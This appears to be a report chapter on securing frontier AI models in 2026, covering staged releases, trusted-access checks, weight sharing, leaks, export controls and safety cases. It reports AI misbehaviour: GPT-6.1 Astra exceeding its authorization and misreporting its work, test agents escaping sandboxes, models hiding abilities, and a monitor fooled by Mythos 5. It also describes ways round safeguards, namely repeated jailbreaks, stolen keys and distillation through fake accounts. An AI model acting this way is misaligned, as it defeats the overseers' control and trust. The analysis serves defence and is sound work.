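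Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which obtain some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock many kinds of forbidden help. Before the launch, its own staff, private testers and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. It argued that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt nearly all new releases.

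If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, the order removed little danger and did customers a lot of harm. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern, according to The National.

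Executive Order 14409 did not protect Anthropic. It states that its section on frontier models creates no compulsory licence, but the government can still use its powers under other laws. SAN reports that a company that lost access sued over the directive, and that its case concerns what export-control law covers, not free speech.

The episode also showed that a developer can withdraw a model quickly while it holds the weights, as both models were off the market the same evening. The Fable line continued after the suspension, and by November OpenAI was comparing its own prices with those of Fable 5.2.

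### Four releases

Developers restricted four notable models in 2026 in quite different ways.

| Model | Who had it first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | A restricted group | Anthropic did not release it generally |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A few partners whose names OpenAI gave to the government | General release about two weeks later |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected customers, with the strongest cyber functions reserved for a small group of testers | Wider release without those functions |
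| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No public release | OpenAI withheld it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Publicly, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", a much stronger power than being told who the partners are. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said it did not want such previews to become the long-term practice.

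Washenko (2026) wrote "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. This scepticism is reasonable, because officials had not yet finished designing the voluntary process, and two weeks earlier the same administration had forced a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI could legally refuse, but it had good reason to expect that refusing would hurt its business.

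OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because users might misuse it, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself might behave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. Filtering customers' requests would not have fixed either fault. The decision delayed an improved Astra by about seven weeks and is the best public evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release.

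Stages can be very short. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI offered its most capable cybersecurity model only to vetted teams, then put models with comparable abilities on open sale two weeks later. PYMNTS concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their own defenders. That goes a little too far, because GPT-6.2 has safeguards against cyber misuse, and attackers have the same tools only if those safeguards fail.

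### Choosing partners and setting safeguards

OpenAI's first testers of Astra's full cyber functions were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen access through another programme, Daybreak Blue, once it was confident the model would help defenders without creating too much potential for misuse.

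Companies applying for such programmes go through "know your customer" checks, a banking term for confirming a client's identity. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber system in February 2026, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*, and presents it as a way to offer powerful functions widely but not to everyone. A sensible check would confirm that the organisation exists, that the applicant works there, and that the organisation's work requires the function requested.

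Executive Order 14409 sets no public criteria for partners chosen with the government. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rejected hospital could then find out which requirement it had failed to meet, and outsiders could see whether a favoured company had been let in without meeting the criteria.

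A developer can use the same weights for every group and vary the instructions, filters and limits, instead of training a separate model for each. Suppose three customers ask Heron to look for security flaws in a program. The server uses the account details sent with each request to look up what that customer may do. For a student, the system explains common kinds of flaw but refuses to attack anything. For a hospital's security team, it examines the hospital's own software and suggests repairs. An approved tester of power-grid equipment can also ask it to show that an attack would work on an isolated copy.

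This arrangement lets the developer loosen restrictions for one customer without affecting the others, and tighten them again within minutes. It also makes account security very important, because anyone who takes over the grid tester's account gets its permissions.

### Ways around the checks

The simplest way to get past customer checks is to pretend to be somebody else. In April, contractors used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without having to deceive anyone about who they were. The number of accounts makes unauthorised access hard to prevent. If a developer approves 1,000 organisations and each gives access to 50 employees, it relies on 50,000 people to protect their passwords. If its checks wrongly approve one organisation in 100, ten of the 1,000 should not have access.

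Approved users can also misuse a model, and their requests may look normal. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* explains that defensive and offensive techniques overlap, so OpenAI combines access controls with monitoring and other measures. A security consultant paid to break into a client's network and a criminal who breaks into the same network may ask Heron identical questions. The developer could require proof that the owner has agreed to the test. That would catch a careless criminal, but not an employee who attacks his own company.

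People without special permission will also try to get round the safeguards. JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that, on OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra let through 8.5%, about a fifth as many as Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and one forbidden answer is rarely enough for a whole attack. But repeated attempts can still get past the safeguards, which is why OpenAI also limits higher-risk accounts. Customers who keep making forbidden requests should lose access well before their tenth attempt.

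Anthropic likewise assumes that some jailbreaks will work. It tries to keep them narrow or hard to find, and monitors use so that it can shut them down. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which it admits hurts its relationships with customers. Stricter filters have a drawback too, since many users complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much.

### Distillation

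A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities while following every rule about what it may ask. Suppose a rival wants its own model to match Heron's skill at finding mistakes in contracts. It sends Heron a million questions about contracts, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, on both. At each word of an answer, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the word Heron used more likely. With enough examples, the student can answer new questions much as Heron would.

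If Heron shows its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the conclusions. It learns even faster if the API reveals the probability Heron assigned to each alternative word. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest that a secure weight module could hide both the reasoning and the probabilities.

Collecting answers for distillation can cost little. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. A single account that asked a million questions about contracts would attract attention, but a thousand false accounts could each ask ten a day, finish in 100 days and look like ordinary lawyers. Identity checks therefore help against distillation, while a limit on each account does little unless the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

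The best evidence on the cost of distillation is still DeepSeek's reported $10,000 case, but DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, so the case does not show how well an outsider could copy a guarded model. Developers seem to take that threat seriously. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* lists distillation among the four areas covered by GPT-6.2's safeguards, alongside biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

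A student model probably won't learn to do things that its teacher always refuses to do, because it gets no examples of them. It may still learn general programming skill from thousands of harmless answers, and its owner can then use that skill without any filters. Early release stages reduce the number of people who could attempt distillation, but partners at those stages can copy more than ordinary customers can, because they have a fuller version of the model.

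### Who benefits from early access

The main argument for giving some users a model early is that they can repair systems before attackers get the same help. OpenAI wrote in its August announcement about Astra that advanced models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses first. If a software company uses Heron to find a flaw and fixes it, everyone who installs the fix benefits, including people who never get access to Heron.

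Releasing a model in stages works only if the partners' head start is long enough. A company that finds 600 flaws and can fix 30 a day needs 20 days, longer than the two weeks GPT-5.6 Sol's partners had. Its customers then have to install the fixes, and small organisations are often slow to do so.

Opponents object to the power this gives companies and officials. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, told The National that the administration's approach was a "power grab" without democratic transparency or accountability. A bank with early access can fix its systems while a rival waits, and whoever chooses the partners can favour friends or punish critics. When the partners' names and the reasons for choosing them are secret, outsiders can't show whether this has happened. Foreign organisations are especially at risk, because the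 June directive excluded people by nationality, whatever work they did.

Two measures in Executive Order 14409 could spread the benefits. The first directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The second sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can share vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. These measures would answer much of the objection if small organisations received the tools and early partners had to report what they found. But participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary, and a company may prefer to fix its own systems without disclosing the flaw.

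Companies delay some releases for commercial reasons rather than safety. OpenAI gave the version of GPT-6.2 for everyday ChatGPT use to paying subscribers first and set no date for free users, whereas it had released GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion users in October. A company may charge for a better product, but it shouldn't cite security to justify a commercial delay.

The case for early access is strongest when the period is short, the criteria are public and partners must share the flaws they find. GPT-5.6 Sol's preview met only the first of these. A developer could meet the other two without giving up much, by publishing its criteria at the start and the partners' names after the preview, except where naming a partner would help an attacker.

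## Sharing weights with trusted partners

In June Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in one evening. It could do so because customers only had a connection to the models, not copies on their own disks. But some partners need their own copy. A nuclear weapons laboratory can't send classified data to a commercial server, and a foreign government may not want its hospitals to depend on a model that somebody abroad can turn off. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said at a G7 lunch that month that American AI companies would suffer if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch".

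Developers want to be able to cut off a partner's access to the model, and many partners would rather they couldn't. How much control each side has depends on where the weights are stored and who can read them.

### Four arrangements

Under the most common arrangement, the partner sends requests to the developer's servers. The partner can't copy the weights because it never holds them. It can retrain the model only if the developer sells retraining as a service, and such retraining can damage the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's API to undo a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. But the developer can inspect the examples before retraining and delete the retrained version afterwards.

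The developer can instead place the weights in a cloud company's data centres and let that company sell access to its own customers. Those customers can use the model only remotely, but the cloud company's administrators may be able to read the weights unless confidential computing prevents it. Withdrawing the model also requires the cloud company's cooperation. In June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off its cloud customers.

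A developer can give a partner encrypted weights, which the partner stores in its own building but can't read. The partner's accelerators use attestation to prove that they are running approved software, and the developer's key server then releases the decryption key. If the developer approves only inference software, the partner can use the model but not retrain it. The developer can withdraw access by refusing the next key request, although a machine that already has the key may keep working until it restarts.

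This arrangement has two weaknesses when the partner runs the site. First, makers of current chips do not promise that the chips will withstand physical attack, and the partner has full physical access to them. Second, a classified network can't contact an outside key server, so the server has to sit inside the partner's network. The developer then depends on the partner to turn the server off, or on software that stops working after a set date.

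Finally, the developer can hand over a readable copy of the weights. The partner can then do anything with it that a thief could, including removing the safeguards. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

| Arrangement | Can the partner copy the weights? | Can it retrain the model or remove safeguards? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
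|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | No, though it can attempt distillation | Only through a service the developer offers | Yes, within minutes |
| Cloud hosting | Customers can't; the host may be able to | Only as far as the developer and host allow | Yes, if the host cooperates |
| Encrypted weights on attested chips | Only in encrypted form, unless it defeats the chip's protection | Only with software the developer has approved | Yes, if the machines have to keep asking for the key |
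| Readable copy | Yes | Yes | No |

### Who holds copies now

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have used more than one of these arrangements. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the lab runs its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions. This keeps Sandia's questions separate from those of other customers without requiring Sandia to hold the weights.

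In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Livermore and Sandia also use. The weights arrived that May. According to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Carrying the disks by hand meant nobody could intercept the weights on a network.

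By late August the model, o3, was running on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said o3 would help study subjects including plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats. It called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

The public announcements leave out most of what a security specialist would ask, including whether Los Alamos may copy or retrain o3, whether its administrators can read the weights or have only an encrypted copy, and what happens to the file when the agreement ends. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports one condition, that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would provide "careful and selective review of use cases".

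OpenAI took a limited risk in sharing o3 because it was already selling access to the model. Anyone who stole the weights would have gained a copy without filters, but no abilities the public hadn't already seen. Sharing an unreleased model in the same way would be much more dangerous. The arrangement may also be hard to end, because a laboratory that depends on a model will resist giving it back. Keating quotes Grider, who was "surprised how fast people became dependent" on the new tool.

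The three laboratories also share the weights of a model they train themselves. Each trains the model on its own data and sends the updated weights to the others. Software averages the three sets into one, and the next round begins. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the memorandum that made this possible, a single document with the rules for managing data and transferring weights. Sharing weights is easier for these laboratories than for a private developer, since all three work for the same government agency and already guard nuclear secrets.

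Much less is public about testing institutes. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, can test models in classified environments, but it is unclear from public reports of its agreements whether the weights move to government machines. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors cover access to checkpoints, but the assessors may not receive copies, and Apollo Research's team will work inside OpenAI. Assessors who work there do not have to guard a copy, but the developer runs the machines on which they check its claims and could limit or watch what they do.

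### LLaMA and Mistral

Both of the leaks that RAND counted began with a developer sharing weights on purpose.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Meta approved applications case by case and allowed only non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded and shared them. That July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

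In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's private models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify its origin. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but didn't demand the copy's removal.

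No public account of either leak involves a break-in. Vetting was supposed to keep the weights among people the developers trusted, but each time one person was enough to defeat it. The consequences were mild because neither model could do much harm and both companies were already publishing other weights. A developer whose model can break into well-protected systems can't expect a leak to have such mild consequences.

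### More hosts, more risk

Suppose five organisations each hold a copy of Heron, the imagined model from earlier, and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 9.6% in a year (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 40% over five years (1 − 0.98²⁵). The 2% is invented because too few leaks are known to measure a real rate.

Hosts are rarely equally careful. If one of the five has a 10% chance of losing its copy in a given year and the others stay at 2%, the chance that at least one copy is lost rises to 17%.

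| What the developer does | Yearly chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.0% |
| Halves the risk at each of the four careful hosts | 13.5% |
| Halves the risk at the careless host | 12.4% |
| Brings the careless host down to 2% | 9.6% |
| Takes the careless host's copy away | 7.8% |

Halving the risk at the worst site reduces the overall risk of theft more than halving it at all the other sites combined. The difference would be larger with a real thief, who would look for a careless host instead of picking one at random.

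Partners can also share one copy of the weights. If Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each had their own installation with a 2% yearly risk of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 5.9%. With one shared machine, it would stay at 2%, as long as the extra users didn't make that machine harder to protect.

The hosts' risks are unlikely to be fully independent. If all five use the same accelerator, one flaw in it could expose every copy in the same week. A thief who needs only one copy gains little from the others, but a shared flaw also raises the risk at hosts that seemed careful.

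### Conditions for a partner

A developer can set conditions before it hands anything over, and most of them lose their force once a copy is gone.

| Condition | What the partner agrees to | What remains of it after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal security | Protecting the copy as well as the developer protects its own | A claim for damages, if the partner fell short |
| Audits | Letting outsiders inspect the site and try to break in | Records that help investigators find out what happened |
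| Marked copies | Accepting a copy with a hidden identifier | Evidence of whose copy leaked |
| Incident notice | Reporting a suspected loss within hours | Time to protect the other copies and warn possible victims |
| Deletion | Erasing the copy when the agreement ends | Nothing, because the new holder never agreed to it |

Equal security matters most, because if Heron's developer works at SL4 and a partner at SL2, a thief only has to beat SL2. The developer needs audits to know whether the partner is keeping its promise, and these are not routine yet. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the field's priorities. A partner with classified buildings may also refuse to let a private company's auditors in.

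To mark a copy, the developer changes it in a way that doesn't noticeably affect its answers. It could nudge 1,000 chosen weights up or down by a tiny amount, in a different pattern for each host, or train each copy to answer one secret question with its own odd phrase. If a copy appears online, the pattern or phrase shows which host it came from. A thief may be able to wipe out the tiny changes by compressing the file, or remove the phrase by retraining the model, and two hosts who compare their files can see where they differ. Marks are still worth having because an employee who expects to be identified may decide not to leak.

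After a loss, the most helpful condition is the one requiring partners to report incidents to the developer. A developer that hears quickly can check other hosts for the same flaw and refuse further keys to any site that holds encrypted weights. In Gekker and colleagues' paper, experts ranked sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance.

Deletion is hard to verify even when nothing has gone wrong. A partner can sign a statement that it has erased Heron, and an auditor can inspect the disks, but neither proves that no other copy exists. Encrypting the weights helps, because the developer can make every encrypted copy useless by destroying the only key, provided that nobody has already extracted the key or the readable weights.

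A contract binds only the people who signed it, and even they sometimes break it. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly adapted for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A developer that a leak would ruin shouldn't rely on damages it might win years later.

### Vetted downloads

*Beyond the Binary* recommends sharing weights with more than a few hand-picked partners, but without releasing them openly. When a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights. The proposal borrows from biomedical databases such as dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which holds similar data on British volunteers. These databases admit only approved users and hold them to security standards.

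A university that wanted Heron's weights might submit a research plan and name the people who would use the model. The developer would check the university's security, send a marked copy of the weights and set a date for deleting it.

Meta also vetted the researchers it gave LLaMA to, but it lost control of the weights in about a week. A stricter programme would check computers as well as people and hold the university responsible for its staff. That should prevent some leaks, but the programme would also have many more than five hosts. If each of 100 universities had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 87%. The comparison with health data is also imperfect, because anyone with the hardware can run a model from one stolen copy of its weights.

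Judging by these numbers, vetted downloads seem to suit models whose eventual leak would be tolerable. *Beyond the Binary* suggests complementing them with sandboxes, where a wider group of researchers can do lower-risk experiments on a model without access to the raw weights. A researcher could send in a program that examines Heron's inner workings and receive only the results. This would support much serious research, although the developer would have to pay for the computers and staff, and limits on outgoing data would rule out some experiments.

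Developers could also try to build protection into the weights. *Beyond the Binary* describes two early methods. Tampering Attack Resistance trains a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove, and Deep-Lock encrypts the weights so that only someone with the key can modify the model. Developers can't yet rely heavily on either method. The paper also acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without them.

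### Does closing access move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make AI less safe. Most countries can't train a frontier model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs there. If people elsewhere can't get a capable model from a supervised source, they may use unapproved tools, depend on foreign clouds, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. That would move activity from partly auditable places to ones that hardly anybody can audit.

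Gomes offers three pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled restricted NVIDIA chips worth at least $160 million. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. And programs that run compressed models on home computers have moved much AI use off cloud services that could monitor it.

This evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but it doesn't measure what happens when a developer withholds weights. The smuggling concerned chips, and the employees were using public tools their own companies had banned. Demand for open models also has other causes. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, and attributes their lead largely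 to price.

The Hugging Face breach is a better example. When the company's staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked their requests, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. The restriction pushed a legitimate user, during an emergency, towards a model outside the developers' supervision. But the restriction was an overcautious filter, and a trusted-access programme could have solved the problem without anyone sharing weights.

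The move can also leave users with weaker protection. In a 2025 government test that the Manhattan Institute cites, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, while the American models complied with 8%. The difference may have narrowed since.

The usual reply is that even a short delay is worth having. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to the Manhattan Institute. If a developer withholds the weights of a model with new hacking abilities, defenders have roughly that long to repair their systems before a similar model is free to download. The lag was six to ten months in 2025, and the argument gets weaker as the lag shrinks. The delay also doesn't help a country that never gets access to the withheld model.

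Gomes compares restricting weights alone with restricting them while offering "governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services at subsidised prices. He thinks the second approach keeps more people on systems that can be audited. He prefers a third, in which weights circulate widely and the chips that run them check how people use them. The advantage is that protection would no longer depend on who has the weights. But many existing chips lack such features, and he admits that older hardware and civil liberties are unsolved problems. Until chips can do this, subsidised and monitored access is the more practical of his proposals.

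The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving American developers the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute concedes that there is only a narrow range in which models are both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A schedule creates pressure to approve a model when its date arrives, so the plan depends on evaluators being able to refuse approval.

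Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would send the world's users to Chinese models without slowing China. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. That seems right, because a developer can test a model before publishing it whatever its competitors do, and can't recall the weights if a problem turns up afterwards.

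### What export controls can do

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad, or in some cases before it shares them with foreigners inside the country. These controls work best for weights at the moment of transfer. If Heron's developer wants to place a copy with a host in another country, officials can refuse the licence or attach security conditions to it.

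The United States introduced such a rule in January 2025, when the Biden administration created a category called 4E091, covering the weights of certain closed models, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay with the same main title as Gomes's paper, points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports. The control on closed weights was presumably rescinded too.

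The June directive to Anthropic was broader, because it required a licence for foreigners to use models whose weights did not move. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this is difficult because export rules deal with things that cross borders, but American developers keep their weights at home and sell the models' abilities worldwide through the cloud.

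According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the directive seems to have been the first to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

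On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review. In mid-summer Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions. So officials can use export controls to choose a developer's partners, at least until a court decides otherwise.

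Export controls can't retrieve a copy of a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a developer has published weights, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A licence requirement does not bind a foreign developer that publishes its own model from abroad. It also does little about misuse at home, as Just Security notes, and checking every customer's identity would defeat the purpose of an open release. Broad rules may also make copies harder to track. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that companies may move to countries with looser rules, leaving officials less able to see where models go.

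American law is also uncertain, because publishing weights may count as speech protected by the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections from the start.

Controlling chips is more promising than controlling files, because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. The rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*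 (2026), officials want to stop such companies from renting chips abroad that they can't buy.

A rule on chips can limit only large-scale use of stolen weights. Heron's one-terabyte file would fit in the memory of 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, or seven if a thief compressed it to four bits per weight, plus a few more for working space. Smugglers have moved far more chips than that. Running Heron for millions of users, or as thousands of agents at once, would take a data centre, which is much harder to hide.

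## Judging whether the layers work together

When a developer gives a partner a copy of a model's weights, a thief can steal that copy from the partner's building without having to get past the developer's guards. The developer has as many protections as before, but fewer of them apply to this theft. To judge the layers together, a reviewer has to work out, for each way the model could cause harm, which protections would have to fail first.

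### Failure paths

The table does this for four things that could go wrong with Heron, the imagined model from earlier.

| Failure path | Hardware and site security | Restricted access | Isolated testing | Limited release and weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the weights from the developer's data centre | In the way | In the way | Not in the way | Not in the way |
| A thief takes the weights from a partner | Only the partner's own | Only the partner's own | Not in the way | Decides beforehand whether the partner has a copy |
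| A customer misuses the model | Not in the way | In the way, through identity checks and filters | Not in the way, though tests can reveal the danger | In the way until the developer admits that group of customers |
| A test agent reaches outside systems | Caps on outgoing data slow a large theft but let short messages through | In the way if the agent needs passwords or permissions | In the way | Not in the way |

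None of these failures has to get through all four layers, and most face only about two. A customer who has passed the identity checks faces little except filters and monitoring. A failure can also move from one path to another. For example, a test agent that escapes into the developer's internal network might find a password there and try to steal the weights without having to get past the physical guards.

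Some protections work only as a pair, so a reviewer should count them as one protection. Suppose Heron's monitoring detects 90% of escapes and the automatic stop then works 90% of the time. Together they end 81% of escapes, so the pair fails 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as either part. In OpenAI's September breakout, the monitoring detected the escape but the automatic stop didn't work.

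### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose a thief must get past four layers, each of which fails in 10% of serious attempts. If the failures are independent, all four fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of attempts, or 0.01%. With only two layers, both fail in 1% of attempts, a hundred times as many.

Now suppose that in 2% of attempts a single fault defeats every layer. The thief succeeds if this fault occurs, or if it doesn't but all the layers fail separately. For n layers, the chance of success is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ. With four layers, that is about 2%, which is about 200 times the chance without the shared fault.

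| Layers in the way | No common cause | 1% common cause | 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.01% |

These percentages are invented, but they show where extra effort helps. For a developer with two layers and a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, adding two more layers would reduce the risk from 2.98% to 2.01%, while halving the chance of a common-cause failure would reduce it to 1.99%. Making existing layers more independent can therefore reduce risk as much as doubling their number.

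Nobody can confirm by testing that four layers together fail in fewer than 0.01% of attempts. To be 95% confident that one layer fails in fewer than 10% of attempts, a developer needs 29 realistic tests in a row without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The same confidence in the 0.01% figure would take almost 30,000 tests without a failure. Any claim to such a low risk therefore has to come from multiplying the layers' individual failure rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently.

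### Where common causes come from

The clearest example so far of the risk from a shared supplier is Irregular, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used for testing. Using the same type of chip at every site that holds the weights creates the same kind of risk.

Layers that look separate on a diagram can fail together if they share credentials. If one administrator's account can change the network rules, approve access to the weights and adjust the monitoring, anyone who steals it can defeat all three protections. The developer can divide these powers among several accounts, so that nobody can both lift a restriction and turn off the monitoring that would detect it.

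A mistaken assumption about the model's ability is harder to deal with. Heron's developer uses the same capability tests to choose a security level, design the sandbox, and decide which customers to admit and whether a partner may hold a copy. If the tests underestimate Heron's hacking skill, all four layers will be too weak, even if each team has met its requirements. Stelling and colleagues note that a model might deliberately hide dangerous abilities. One remedy is to set some protections regardless of test scores, such as keeping every frontier model off the live internet during training.

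Using AI to guard AI may create another common cause of failure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor trained much like the model it watches may have the same blind spots. Anthropic found something similar when one of its monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken claims to be in a simulation. A developer could add a second monitor based on another company's open-weight model, run on the developer's own servers. That monitor might be less capable but would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

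### Safety cases

A reviewer needs a document that connects all these protections to the failures they should prevent, and a safety case can be that document. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that a safety case's argument must be structured, defensible and tied to a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing a system as well as deploying it.

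Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that a safety case for frontier AI can use: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that the protections would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

Suppose Heron's developer wants to show that a training run won't harm outside systems. It might argue that Heron can't break out of a virtual machine, that a network block would stop it if it did, and that it rarely tries to evade restrictions. If the developer lists the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, a reviewer can look for assumptions that appear more than once. For example, the developer may have designed the network block for an attacker as skilled as Heron appeared to be in tests. If the tests underestimated that skill, the inability and control arguments both fail.

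The developer also has to say how much risk it accepts, because otherwise "safe enough" has no fixed meaning. Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining the risk they accept. The policies were also weak on loss of control, where companies typically described open research questions instead of protections.

On 28 September 2026, eight days after its second breakout, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star", and is working on a framework to codify the practice.

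The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should penalise attempts to hack the test environment.
- They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run may not go on.
- Copies of the model from the training run itself should attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch.
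- Transcripts should go into write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them later.
- Serious alerts should reach a person on call and pause the run automatically.

Using the model in training as the attacker is a good way to guard against underrating its ability, because the attacks get stronger as the model does. This works only if the model attacks at full ability, so the developer should also use other attackers. Write-once storage lets investigators check what an agent did without relying on the agent's account.

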